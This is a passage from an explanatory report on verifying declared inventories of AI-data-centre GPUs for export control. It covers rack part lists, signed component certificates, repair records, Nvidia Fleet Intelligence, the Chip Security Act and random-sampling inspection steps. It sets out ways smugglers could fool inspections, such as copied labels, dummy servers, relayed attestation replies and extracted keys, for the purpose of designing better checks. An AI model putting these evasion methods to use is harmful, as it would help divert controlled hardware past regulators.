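These cases all involve gaming cards. The Reuters account of H100 repairs mentions circuit-board faults and replacement parts, but not chips being moved to other boards. An H100 package is larger than a gaming chip's and costs far more to ruin, though a workshop that converts thousands of gaming cards has much of the equipment needed to move one.

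### One rack, several hundred parts

The GB300 NVL72, the type of rack that Bloomberg traced to a data-centre project in Shanghai, has one number on its frame and hundreds of parts inside. Nvidia's *Appendix B* and *System Hardware & Components* give these totals for a single rack.

| Part | Number in one rack |
|---|---|
| Compute trays | 18 |
| Blackwell Ultra GPUs | 72, four in each compute tray |
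| Grace processors | 36, two in each compute tray |
| ConnectX-8 network adapters | 72, on 36 boards |
| BlueField-3 network cards | 18 |
| Switch trays | 9 |
| Switch chips connecting the GPUs | 18 |
| Power shelves | 8, with 48 power supplies |
| Management switches | 2 |
| Drives | 90 or 162 |

These add up to at least 427 parts, though not every one has its own printed serial number. For example, two network adapters on one board may share a number. *SuperCluster GB300 NVL72* (2026), a Supermicro datasheet, describes each compute tray as holding two "superchips", which works out to one Grace processor and two GPUs per superchip. If Nvidia numbers the superchip as a single board, the rack may have only 36 superchip serial numbers for its 72 GPUs. A registry that counts dies would need 144 entries, since each GPU package contains two computing dies.

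The drive total is uncertain because one Nvidia document lists four data drives per tray and the other lists eight. They also give different figures for GPU memory, with 720 gigabytes per tray in one and 1,152 in the other. Supermicro's datasheet matches the larger figure. The number of BlueField cards varies too. Supermicro offers up to two per tray, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's newest top-tier AI supercomputers deployed for the first time* lists 36 in the racks that Dell built for the cloud company CoreWeave. Nvidia tells customers to get the exact parts list from the company that builds the rack, and a registry should get it there too.

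Suppose a company in Malaysia owns two racks and its technicians swap four compute trays between them during maintenance. Both racks' plates are still genuine and all 144 GPUs are still in the room. If the company later sells one rack to a buyer in another country, the record will list the wrong country for 16 GPUs, even though nobody has lied.

If the registry has the parts list, an inspector can often work out what happened from which numbers changed together. Replacing a compute tray changes the numbers of four GPUs, two processors, four network adapters and at least one BlueField card. Replacing a superchip changes those of one processor and two GPUs. If only one GPU's number has changed, that needs more explanation when the builder's technicians can replace only whole superchips, so the inspector should ask the builder which parts technicians replace as a unit.

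### Parts lists that the server maker signs

Server makers already sell a way to tie a machine's parts together, called a platform certificate. It is defined by the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM standard. In the certificate, the maker lists the machine's components and names the TPM on its main board. The maker signs the certificate, so nobody else can change the list without detection. A verifier checks that the TPM holds the right key, then compares the list with the components in the machine. A forger who wanted to use the certificate with a different server would have to move the TPM too.

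Dell's version is Secured Component Verification. NCC Group's *Secured Component Verification* (2021), a security review that Dell commissioned, describes how it works on servers:

1. After assembling the server, Dell runs a program on it that collects identifiers from the components.
2. Dell signs the list, together with a public key whose private key is inside the server's BMC.
3. Dell stores this certificate in the BMC and checks the components against it again before shipping.
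4. The customer starts the server from a trusted copy of an operating system, downloads Dell's tool and runs it.
5. The tool checks Dell's signature, tests whether the BMC holds the private key, and compares the components with the list.

The result is "Match" or "Mismatch", with details of any part that differs. An optional setting also reports components that have changed places, according to Dell (2022).

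HPE, another large server maker, has a comparable tool, though Dell advertises its own as faster in *Verify Servers Out-of-Band and at Scale*. For personal computers, Dell also supplies certificates that an outsider can check without Dell's software, and its *How to Validate Secured Component Verification (on Device) Certificates* explains how to do this with a tool from the US Department of Defense. An inspector who distrusted the maker's software would want the same option for servers.

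#### What the lists leave out

Dell designed the scheme to detect when someone intercepts a server on its way to the customer. It assumes the customer is honest and wants to know if this happened. NCC Group's review did not cover attacks inside the factory or parts that were already compromised when they reached Dell.

In a registry inspection, the customer is the one who might cheat, and the component numbers are the weak point. NCC Group found that only the BMC and the TPM could answer a fresh challenge. The other components only report their identifiers, so a substitute that reported a copied number would probably pass. The report is still better evidence than an ordinary BMC inventory, because Dell's BMC won't start altered firmware, and an owner who replaced the whole BMC wouldn't have the key.

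Dell's component lists cover accelerators poorly. The 2022 list includes processors, memory, power supplies, drives, network cards and "PCIe add-on cards", but has no entry for GPUs. A plug-in GPU might count as an add-on card, but the modules in large AI servers don't use add-on card slots. The same edition excluded the C4140, a Dell server built to hold four GPUs. A later edition covers Dell's cloud servers, but its component list still has no GPU entry. Dell updated its documentation for version 2.9.0 in September 2026, so a registry would have to check whether the newest list includes the accelerators it covers.

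A maker could extend the signed list to accelerators by including the public key from each GPU's device certificate. An inspector could then challenge the GPUs as well as the BMC, and a copied serial number would no longer be enough to pass. NCC Group expected Dell's design to accommodate such checks as component makers introduced them. But the list would prove only which GPUs left the factory in that server. GPUs since moved to another building could still answer the challenge over a network, so the inspector would first have to disconnect the server from outside networks.

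Racks need a longer list, and more than one company would have to contribute to it. Each switch tray in the GB200 rack has five security chips and a TPM, each with its own certificate, but Nvidia doesn't describe any certificate that ties the six to one another or to the tray's serial number. If GB300 racks are arranged the same way, their nine switch trays contain 54 certified identities that somebody would have to link.

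### What a repair should leave behind

The signed list describes a server as it left the factory. Dell's server guide says the scheme doesn't cover replaced parts, and *How to Get Support for Secured Component Verification* rules out support for components added or changed later. *How to Use Secured Component Verification (on Cloud)* says the online version for personal computers is valid for 30 days after delivery, or until the hardware changes. After the first repair, an honest owner's server will show a mismatch at every inspection.

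*Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Boyens, Brown and colleagues, 2022) is a guide to checking computers from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Eclypsium, a security company that worked on the project, quotes its definitions in *The Root of Supply Chain Security*. Under them, a genuine device keeps its integrity as long as nobody makes an unauthorised or unexpected change to it. The guide also covers provenance, a device's full history, including any work on its components. By that standard, an old mismatch is acceptable if a record explains it.

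The Trusted Computing Group's format provides for such a record through a later certificate, called a delta, which lists only what has changed since the original. A registry could ask for the same information in a simpler form, since most of the work is in collecting it.

| Entry in the repair record | Example |
|---|---|
| Date, site and reason | 3 March, data centre in Johor, memory errors |
| Position | Server 114, GPU slot 3 |
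| Removed part | Module serial number and the GPU's public key |
| Installed part | Module serial number and the GPU's public key |
| Who did the work | Name of the technician and the repair company |
| Where the removed part went | Returned to Nvidia, with the return number |
| Signatures | The repair company, the owner and whoever received the removed part |

An inspector should first check the entry that records where the removed part went. An owner who wants to sell a working H100 to a smuggler can report it as broken, install a replacement and keep the declared total unchanged. The owner's signature doesn't prevent this, and a friendly repair company could sign too. A receipt from Nvidia is much better evidence, because Nvidia gains nothing by claiming to have a GPU it never received.

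The old module's entry should stay open after the repair. Nvidia or another company might repair and resell the module, and its serial number would then legitimately appear under a new owner. The entry should close only when there is a record that the chip package itself was destroyed, since a workshop may have removed the chip from a scrapped board to remount it on another.

The record for a remounted chip needs the old board's number, the new board's number and the die ID they have in common. Chinese repair companies are unlikely to provide such records, since those in the Reuters report wouldn't let the reporters name them.

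### How a missing record looks from outside

An inspector who finds an undocumented change can learn a lot by comparing the module's serial number with the GPU's key, or with the GPU's die ID if it has no key. The table applies only if the inspector has read both reliably.

| Serial number | Key or die ID | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Different | Someone copied the old number to a replacement module, or put another chip on the old board |
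| Different | Same | Someone moved the chip to another board, or changed the board's number |
| Different | Different | Someone replaced the module, and the old one is unaccounted for |

An ordinary warranty replacement without paperwork looks the same as a diverted GPU with a substitute in its slot. The inspector has to ask where the old module went and then look for it, starting with the modules returned to the manufacturer. If the owner can't say and the manufacturer never received it, the registry should list the old module as missing and record the new one as a separate purchase.

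Some gaps in a registry are inevitable. Suppose it covers a million GPUs and 20,000 need replacing each year. If owners lose the paperwork for 1% of those, 200 modules a year will be unaccounted for without any smuggling. A smuggler could hide a similar number among them. The gaps are more suspicious if they cluster at one company, or if a site reports several times as many failures as others running the same model. A repair company is also worth inspecting if it signs for many removed modules and none of them reaches a manufacturer or scrapyard.

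## Who can read and check the identifiers

To trace a missing module, an inspector needs records from the manufacturer, the repair company and the owner, but has no automatic right to see them. The table lists what each party can do today with a server that contains Nvidia's Hopper or Blackwell GPUs. "Verify" means checking an identifier without relying on the owner's word.

| Party | What it can see | What it can verify | Whose consent it needs |
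|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Its own sales and certificate records | Any signed report that reaches it | The operator's, once it has sold the GPU |
| Server maker | Serial numbers of the server and the parts it installed, and the first buyer | Its signed parts list, on models that have one | The operator's, after delivery |
| Reseller | Numbers on boxes and invoices, and the next buyer | Labels, if it opens the box | Nobody's, while it owns the goods |
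| Operator | Every label and every number that software reports | GPU certificates | Nobody's, but it needs Nvidia's data to check firmware and revocation |
| Cloud tenant | Whatever the operator's container or virtual machine shows | GPU certificates, if the operator's setup lets signed reports through | The operator's |
| Lender | The numbers a borrower lists as collateral | Labels, if it sends someone to look | The borrower's, usually through the loan contract |
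| Customs or export officer | Shipping documents and labels | Labels, and the goods themselves | Nobody's at its own border; abroad, usually the operator's and the host government's |
| Foreign inspector | Whatever an agreement allows | GPU certificates, using Nvidia's public root | The operator's and the host government's |

Nvidia learns more about a GPU it has sold only if the customer uses one of Nvidia's online services, returns the module or lets Nvidia's staff visit. Nvidia visits some customers to check that shipped products are still where they should be, but it hasn't published how many sites it visits or which identifiers its staff compare.

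Resellers handle the hardware between the manufacturer and the operator, and new American rules give them more reason to keep good records. In November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). An American reseller with a hub in Malaysia told Martin that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance.

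Cloud operators want customers, so a regulator could get access to GPUs by renting them under an ordinary company's name. It could then challenge the GPUs with its own nonces and record their public keys. It would see only the GPUs that the operator chose to rent out, and it wouldn't learn where they were. But if a rented GPU's key belonged to a module that another company had declared, one of the two companies would have to explain the discrepancy.

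Customs officers can open a box without asking the owner, but the servers inside are switched off. A GPU can't sign anything without power and a working host, so officers normally have only labels and paperwork to check. A lender's collateral, by contrast, is often already running. A bank could make a loan conditional on a list of serial numbers and GPU keys, and on the right to check them.

American export officers have the clearest legal interest in chips abroad but few people to look for them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could accept checks by outside auditors, although *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that no system for accrediting such auditors exists.

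### Nvidia Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia addresses the access problem with Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service that collects data from an operator's servers and shows it on a website. Nvidia introduced it in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. Data-centre GPU owners, operators and cloud tenants can all use it.

The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server, then creates an enrolment code on Nvidia's website and runs a command that links the server to the operator's account. According to Nvidia's *Inventory*, a page of the service's user guide, the server should appear in the operator's list within about five minutes.

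The agent collects GPU temperature, power use, workload, memory use and errors, along with details of the processors, network, disks, driver and operating system. It doesn't change the server's settings. Nvidia (2026) publishes the agent's source code, and the operator can have the agent write its output to a local file, so a customer can see what it would send.

#### The daily integrity check

Once a day, or whenever the operator asks, the agent sends signed measurements from each supported GPU to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which returns a pass or a fail to Fleet Intelligence. The operator sees the result on the website and can download a report covering the whole fleet.

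According to Nvidia's introduction to Fleet Intelligence, the service's signed check works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. The service also monitors Hopper GPUs such as the H100, but without the signed check, even though they hold certified keys. For an H100, it therefore relies solely on what the operator's own software reports, and an operator who can make a driver display a false serial number can probably deceive the service's agent too.

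On newer GPUs, an altered agent could still relay the request, and a daily check doesn't prevent this if nobody times the reply. Nvidia's introduction also doesn't specify who chooses the nonce, so it isn't clear that the check would reject an old report.

The service covers only the servers that the operator enrols, so a company that kept 200 GPUs in an undeclared building could still get a perfect report.

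#### How the tool finds a location

Before the launch, an Nvidia official described a feature that would use the GPUs' confidential-computing functions to estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia-run servers, according to TRT World. Nvidia compared its accuracy to that of other internet-based services, TechRound reported. That is probably accurate enough to identify the country a chip is in, which Nvidia confirmed to Reuters the tool could do, but it wouldn't identify a building.

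The user guide describes a much weaker method, in which operators sort their servers into "compute zones", which can represent physical locations, and the agent passes the zone's name to Nvidia when the server enrols. An operator could enrol a server in Shanghai under a zone called Johor. Neither the guide's inventory page nor Nvidia's introduction describes the delay measurement, so it isn't clear from them whether the released tool checks the zone name against anything.

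#### The announcement of 30 November 2026

On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require non-US "neoclouds", companies that mainly rent out GPUs, to use Fleet Intelligence so that customers could verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. The service already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Jensen Huang was about to appear before Congress, where lawmakers wanted answers about advanced chips reaching China. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that Nvidia had previously opposed tighter controls.

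The 100,000 GPUs are a small part of the market, equal to 2.5% of the four million H100s in Baker and colleagues' replacement estimate. Nvidia hasn't said how many of them are Blackwell or Vera Rubin GPUs that can pass the signed check. Because the operators enrolled so far chose to join, the figure is evidence that the software works at scale for willing customers, but it is almost no evidence about diversion.

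TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* notes that Nvidia hasn't disclosed how it will enforce the rule or what happens to a company that doesn't comply. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that Nvidia gave neither a start date nor the method for checking locations during audits. Nvidia also didn't explain whether BIS would get its own access to the results. If the customer downloads the report and then gives it to auditors, the customer could edit it first.

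Nvidia's obvious penalty would be to refuse further sales. This would worry a cloud company that wants Vera Rubin GPUs next year, but it would matter much less to a shell company that has already resold its servers. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) told Transformer that smuggling usually goes through shell companies or distributors in third countries (*Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*).

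Smugglers could also avoid the rule by claiming to fall outside its scope. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case say that the Southeast Asian buyer ordered servers as though for its own use. A company that claims to rent nothing out might argue that it isn't a neocloud.

Resellers may spread Fleet Intelligence further than the rule does. The reseller Martin interviewed said it would gladly promise to install the tool if that helped its customers get approval for GPUs.

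### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make voluntary checks of this kind mandatory. Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported on 4 December 2026 that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the Chip Security Act needed, had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Both chambers still had to pass the bill, as they have done every year for half a century.

The final text wasn't public at that point, but Eastland's sources said negotiators had made only minimal changes. The nearest public version is Representative Bill Huizenga's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a June proposal to add the Act to the House defence bill.

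Huizenga's version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. The definition includes these options:

| Way to comply | Who does the checking | Identifier it would probably rely on |
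|---|---|---|
| Periodic on-site audits or inventories | Someone who visits the approved site | Printed and stored serial numbers |
| Periodic attestations that every chip is accounted for | A company with its headquarters in the United States, its subsidiary, or another that Commerce considers reliable | The company's own records |
| Location checks by signal | A trusted landmark server | The key inside the chip |

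In the second option, "attestation" means a company's statement, with no signature from the chip. The company would also have to certify that it has continuous control over the chips, including their repair and disposal. An American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia could therefore comply through its own statements.

The first option has a different weakness. Rehman points out that "periodic" doesn't mean random, and that owners who expect a visit can move incriminating equipment beforehand. The dummy servers allegedly set out before two audits in the Supermicro case show that this worry is realistic. Commerce could still choose random visits when it writes the rules.

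#### What the Act requires of identity

The Act is mainly about location. It also lets Commerce keep a record of covered chips, with each chip's location and current user, and require companies to supply the information for it. Such a record would effectively be a chip registry. But Commerce isn't required to keep one, and the provision doesn't specify which identifier should distinguish one chip from another. A list of module serial numbers would apparently be enough.

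The Congressional Budget Office estimated the cost of the March version of the bill in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). It expects that companies would already have the information. It estimates that the government would spend $12 million from 2026 to 2031 on ten extra staff at BIS, who would write rules, process licences, find unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The listed work doesn't include visiting data centres, so someone else would presumably have to do most of the counting.

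The June text at least addresses spoofing directly. The rules could require companies to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, including when there is evidence of tampering or falsification. From the second year, Commerce would also have to estimate what it would cost an evader to defeat each method at scale. That estimate would be more useful to a registry than almost anything the industry has published.

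Other provisions limit the checks. The text doesn't direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to a chip, so the first checks would probably have to use the keys that chips already contain. It also doesn't direct Commerce to cover chips that are not designed or marketed for AI data centres. This would probably exclude the RTX 4090s that Lava found at Chinese addresses, although the United States restricts their export. Commerce could also waive the requirements, after notifying Congress, if they unduly burden American competitiveness and conditions about national security and foreign competition are met.

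#### Whether the checks are feasible

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment.

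Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account needs outside support. Nvidia provided some less than three weeks later, when it required foreign neoclouds to use a tool that it says can verify location. That requirement makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible. The association's description, "untested," is easier to defend, because a location check that works for willing customers may still fail against an owner who relays answers or copies keys.

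Cost is unlikely to be the deciding objection. IAPS estimates that a software-only check based on delays would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer attributes a higher estimate to IAPS, of 100 to 500 landmark servers at roughly $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The lower estimate may be based on fewer servers or existing ones. Even $12.5 million a year is small compared with the $510 million of servers that prosecutors say went to China in about three weeks of 2025.

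The industry got some of what it asked for. In July 2025 the association and other trade groups called for a review of technical feasibility before any legislation. The June text would require Commerce to begin one on the day the Act becomes law and to report within 210 days. If the Act became law in December 2026, the report would be due around July 2027 and the final rules by December 2027.

### China's complaint about back doors

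Foreign customers also worry that an American company able to check a chip might be able to control it. The United States banned exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and reversed the ban about three months later. Beijing then raised security concerns about the chip, according to Windows Central, and China's cybersecurity regulator asked Nvidia whether location features could act as back doors, or hidden ways into a customer's system.

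Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, answered in a blog post that the company's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). Nvidia argued that hackers would find and use any secret way in. It also says it can't control a machine through the monitoring software.

Locating a chip, reading its data and switching it off are separate abilities, and a location check needs only the first. Transformer makes the same point about the Chip Security Act, which requires neither a back door nor a kill switch. Huizenga's text states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. But the text doesn't forbid Commerce to require either under other powers.

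A Chinese operator still has reasons for doubt. It can read the source code of the Fleet Intelligence agent but not the GPU's firmware, which is closed and which only Nvidia can sign. Nvidia can deny having a back door, but outsiders can't easily check that denial or rule out a back door in a later update. The agent also keeps an American company informed of how many GPUs a customer has and how heavily it uses them, which some customers would consider sensitive even without a back door.

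American politics may strengthen the suspicion. According to the news site Infobae, Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require each advanced processor to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. A processor that will not run without a valid licence is close to what Nvidia calls a kill switch.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, an American group, objects that mandatory location verification could create vulnerabilities in the systems the chips power. This is a reasonable concern about any new program on a server. Lava found copies of Nvidia's DCGM Exporter that operators had left open to the internet, and the Fleet Intelligence agent can publish its readings over a network. But a check that reuses a key and signing function already in the GPU adds much less risk than a remote switch would.

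### Certificates that don't come from the maker

An inspector who distrusts Nvidia's services can check a GPU's signature offline with the published root certificate, but on every visit still has to trust that Nvidia has certified only real GPUs.

Under the Open Compute Project draft, a regulator would have to trust the maker only once, when issuing its own certificate for the device. An American regulator and a Chinese one could each issue a certificate for the same GPU.

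The difficult step is the first, when a regulator must be sure that the key it is about to certify belongs to the device it is examining. In the existing SPDM procedure, the device sends a certificate request signed only with the new key. This proves that someone holds the key, but not that the device does, so an owner could submit a key created on a laptop. Under the draft, the regulator sends a nonce, and the device returns the request signed a second time with a key the maker has already certified. The regulator checks both signatures before issuing its certificate.

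A regulator should do this first check with the server disconnected from outside networks, so that the owner can't relay the request. The draft allows for other evidence at this stage, which could include the module's serial number, its sales record and an inspection of the board.

Some of a device's keys also depend on its start-up firmware and its owner's settings. A certificate for such a key stops working after an update and works again if the owner restores the old version. This helps a customer leasing a server, because a valid certificate shows that nobody has changed the configuration since the customer approved it. But a regulator would get a false alarm after every such update.

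A registry that already stores each GPU's public key provides much of the same benefit without the extra certificate. The certificate helps people without access to the registry, which is a confidential list of every company's chips. For example, a bank in Singapore or a customs officer in Rotterdam could use the certificate to check a running GPU against the regulator's root.

None of this is ready for GPUs in data centres, because the draft is unfinished and Nvidia hasn't announced that its GPUs will accept a regulator's certificates. The operator would still have to give the regulator access for the first check.

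## Checking a declared inventory step by step

Once an operator lets an inspector in, the inspector has to decide which machines to check and in what order. Suppose a cloud company declares 10,000 servers at one data centre in Johor, each with eight H200 GPUs. The declaration gives each server's chassis serial number, its position in the building and the serial numbers of its eight modules. Suppose also that Nvidia reports each GPU's public key when it sells the modules, so the registry holds all 80,000 keys. At an hour per server, one inspector would need about five years of full-time work to check them all, so most of the servers will only get a check on paper.

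### Checks before the visit

The inspector should start with the server maker's shipment records, because a short program can compare all 10,000 entries with them. A number the maker never issued is false or mistyped. If the number belongs to a server sold to a different customer, the company needs to explain why, such as by showing a resale. The inspector should also look for servers the maker sold to the company that are missing from the declaration. If the maker shipped 10,400 servers, the company has to show the other 400 or say who has them.

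Comparing totals can reveal large gaps, as it did with Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. According to a Bloomberg report reposted by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, customs records list 136,000 Nvidia GPUs that Megaspeed imported between 2023 and November 2025. More than half were Blackwell GPUs, but Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand of those when they visited Megaspeed's data centres. An Nvidia official said Nvidia had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware hadn't gone to China, but declined to say whether the stored totals matched. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* reports that American officials had noticed a similar gap between Megaspeed's imports and its disclosed data-centre capacity. Servers can wait in a warehouse until a building is ready, so the gap doesn't prove diversion. A full count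 of the stored GPUs, with their serial numbers, would largely settle whether any were diverted.

Customs data can also help when a maker won't share its records. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, used such data to find 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. It counted only chips that the documents explicitly name, so it would miss a shipment with a false description.

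The next check is a search for duplicates across the whole registry, which misses a cloned number if only one copy is on record. Suppose the company in Johor has sent 500 of its servers to Shanghai and replaced them with dummies with copied labels. Nobody declares the servers in Shanghai, so each number is in the registry only once, and the search finds nothing unless a number also appears in another source, such as a loan filing. Otherwise, somebody has to inspect the dummies in person.

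### How many servers to open

The inspector then draws a random sample. If a given share of the servers is false, each draw has a chance of 1 − false share of landing on a genuine one. The chance that every server in the sample is genuine is that number multiplied by itself once for each server drawn. The inspector wants this chance to be no more than 1 − confidence, which gives the sample size:

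n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − false share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the inspector rounds the result up to a whole server. At 95% confidence, the formula gives these samples for the site in Johor:

| False share | False servers | GPUs they should contain | Servers to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 4,000 | 59 |
| 2% | 200 | 1,600 | 149 |
| 1% | 100 | 800 | 299 |

The size of the site hardly matters. An inspector would also need 59 servers to find a 5% false share among 100,000.

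The formula treats each server as if it went back into the pool after the draw. A real inspector doesn't check the same server twice, which helps slightly. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) gives the exact probability for a finite list:

chance of drawing at least one false server = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

N is the number of servers on the list, k is the number of false ones, n is the sample size, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 100 false servers in Johor, the exact sample size is 294 instead of 299. With only ten, it is about 2,590 instead of 2,995, and either would be impractical. The paper describes random audits as effective against widespread manipulation and weak against a handful of bad items. An audit of 10% of a list has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one bad item if there are fifty,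 but only a 10% chance if there is just one.

Many verification regimes are based on the same arithmetic. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), which applies it to inspecting satellites for nuclear warheads, gives the International Atomic Energy Agency's system for the Non-Proliferation Treaty as an example.

An inspector who checks 59 servers would catch a site with 500 or more false servers at least 95% of the time. If all 59 are genuine, that doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the company is honest. A site with 100 false servers would pass the same inspection 55% of the time. At the $30,000 a GPU that Baker and colleagues assumed for the H100, the 5% sample allows for a loss of up to $120 million of hardware and the 1% sample for up to $24 million. A regulator has to choose the sample size based on how much missing hardware it can tolerate.

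An owner who wants to remove 800 GPUs could empty 100 servers or take one GPU from each of 800. If the inspector checks all eight GPUs in each of 59 servers, the chance of detecting the removal is about 45% in the first case and more than 99% in the second. Smugglers are therefore less likely to be caught if they take whole servers, which are also easier to sell.

### When the sample misleads

The arithmetic assumes that the inspector chooses at random, that nobody substitutes anything after the draw, and that the check never makes a mistake.

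The sample proves nothing if the owner chooses the servers or can predict which ones will be chosen. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes a check in which inspectors name a random sample of chips by their unique identifiers and the operator must then provide access to them. The owner should hand over a final declaration before the draw, so that it can't correct entries once it knows which servers will be checked. An owner who suspects the inspector of singling out particular customers could take part in the draw. For example, the owner and the inspector could each choose a secret number, and a computer could use the sum to pick the servers.

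Substitution takes little work. If 5% of the servers in Johor are dummies, a sample of 59 will include about three. While the inspector is elsewhere, staff could move those dummies' labels onto three genuine servers outside the sample. The inspector can make this harder by drawing ten servers at a time, sending a colleague to each rack straight away, and putting a numbered seal on every server after its check so that it can't be presented again under another number. If the registry holds device keys, a substitute's keys also won't match those registered under its label.

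Owners can make substitutions between visits too. The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported in December 2025 that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was using Blackwell chips that had first been in data centres abroad. According to Bloomberg Law's summary, *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), smugglers dismantled the equipment and shipped it after it had passed inspection by server companies. Even checking every server would not prevent this, because they may all be genuine on the day of the visit. Short-notice visits at random times would leave the owner unsure how long the racks could stay empty. Scher and Thiergart suggest security cameras, mainly to ensure that declared chips don't leave the building.

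A check that sometimes misses a false server needs a larger sample. The inspector multiplies the false share in the formula by the chance of recognising a false server:

n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − false share × chance of recognising one)

If 5% of the servers are false, the sample grows from 59 to 119 when the inspector recognises half of the false servers, and to 299 when the inspector recognises one in five. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) makes a similar adjustment when it calculates how many chips a verifier must sample to catch a prohibited training run. It multiplies the chance that a sampled chip took part in the run by the chance that the chip still holds a stored trace of it.

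This correction works only when the mistakes are random. If labels have been copied perfectly, checking 59 servers by a second method is much more useful than reading the labels on all 10,000.

### At the racks

For each server in the sample, the inspector works through the identifiers from the outside in.

1. Photograph the chassis label in position before anyone touches the server, and compare it with the declaration.
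2. Have a technician shut the server down and open it. Photograph the labels on all eight modules and look for damaged adhesive or a board design that doesn't fit the model.
3. Close the server and start it from the inspector's own drive, with a clean operating system and driver. An empty shell fails here.
4. Read the stored serial numbers by two routes, once through the driver and once through the BMC.
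5. Cut the room off from outside networks, including the separate network that serves the BMCs. Send each GPU its own fresh random number and save the signed reports and certificates.
6. Run a short memory and speed test on each GPU.
7. Compare the label, the stored number and the public key of each GPU with the same line of the registry.

The last step is easy to get wrong because eight genuine keys and eight genuine serial numbers can still belong to different modules. The inspector has to check that each key and the serial number paired with it come from the same module.

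Cutting off the room's network connection can be expensive because it interrupts every customer with work there. Unplugging every network cable from only the sampled servers costs less, and it also stops them from passing a challenge to a GPU in the next rack. Either way, the inspector can check for revoked certificates only after reconnecting.

If each server takes an hour, four teams would need about two working days for 59 servers and more than nine for 299.

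### Which check catches which fraud

The table assumes that a competent forger has made the visible labels match the declaration, and that the registry pairs each module's serial number with its GPU's key.

| Fraud | Shipment records and duplicate search | Labels | Stored numbers by two routes | Key challenge with the room cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine label moved to a dummy | No, if nobody declares the original | Only if moving it left damage | Yes, because the dummy won't start | Yes, because nothing answers |
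| Stored serial number rewritten on a substitute | Only if somebody else declares the same number | No | Only if one route still gives the old number | Yes, because the key is wrong |
| Die remounted on another board | Only if the declaration gives a board number that the maker never sold | Sometimes, from the board's design | Only if the forger left the new board's own number in its memory | Yes, because the key belongs with another serial number |
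| Answer relayed from a GPU elsewhere | No | No | Only if the forger didn't rewrite the substitute's number | Yes, because the answers stop |
| Key extracted and copied | No | No | Only if the forger didn't rewrite the substitute's number | No |
| Undeclared chip | Only if the records show that this owner bought it | No | No | No |

The cryptographic key challenge catches four of the six frauds, including the moved labels in the Supermicro case. If the registry held no keys, the challenge would still expose a dummy or a relay, but it couldn't distinguish the declared GPU from another genuine one with a false serial number. For older GPUs without certified keys, such as the A100, the inspector has only the first three checks and a timing fingerprint, if somebody has recorded one.

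An owner who has extracted a GPU's key can pass the checks in every column, and the speed test in step 6, by also installing a working GPU of the same model and rewriting its serial number. The inspector's best remaining option is to move a few modules to a trusted server and challenge them there, where each substitute would have to answer with its own key. For now, this fraud probably requires the capabilities of a government laboratory.

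Keeping a chip off the inventory takes only a shell company to buy it and an unlisted building to house it, not a laboratory. The number of chips hidden this way could be large. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), from the American think tank CNAS, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. That median would fill 17,500 eight-GPU servers, more than the whole site in Johor.

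Baker and colleagues therefore treat the search for undeclared computing power as separate from checking what a state has declared. They suggest whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about the fraud and how loyal they are. Power meters can help inside a known building if hidden servers make up a large share of the total. If each server draws about 10 kilowatts, the declared servers in Johor use 100 megawatts, and 200 hidden ones would add only 2%. Normal changes in workload and cooling could easily hide that. Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips through the supply chain because they expect secret data centres to be hard to find.

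### Mismatches at an honest site

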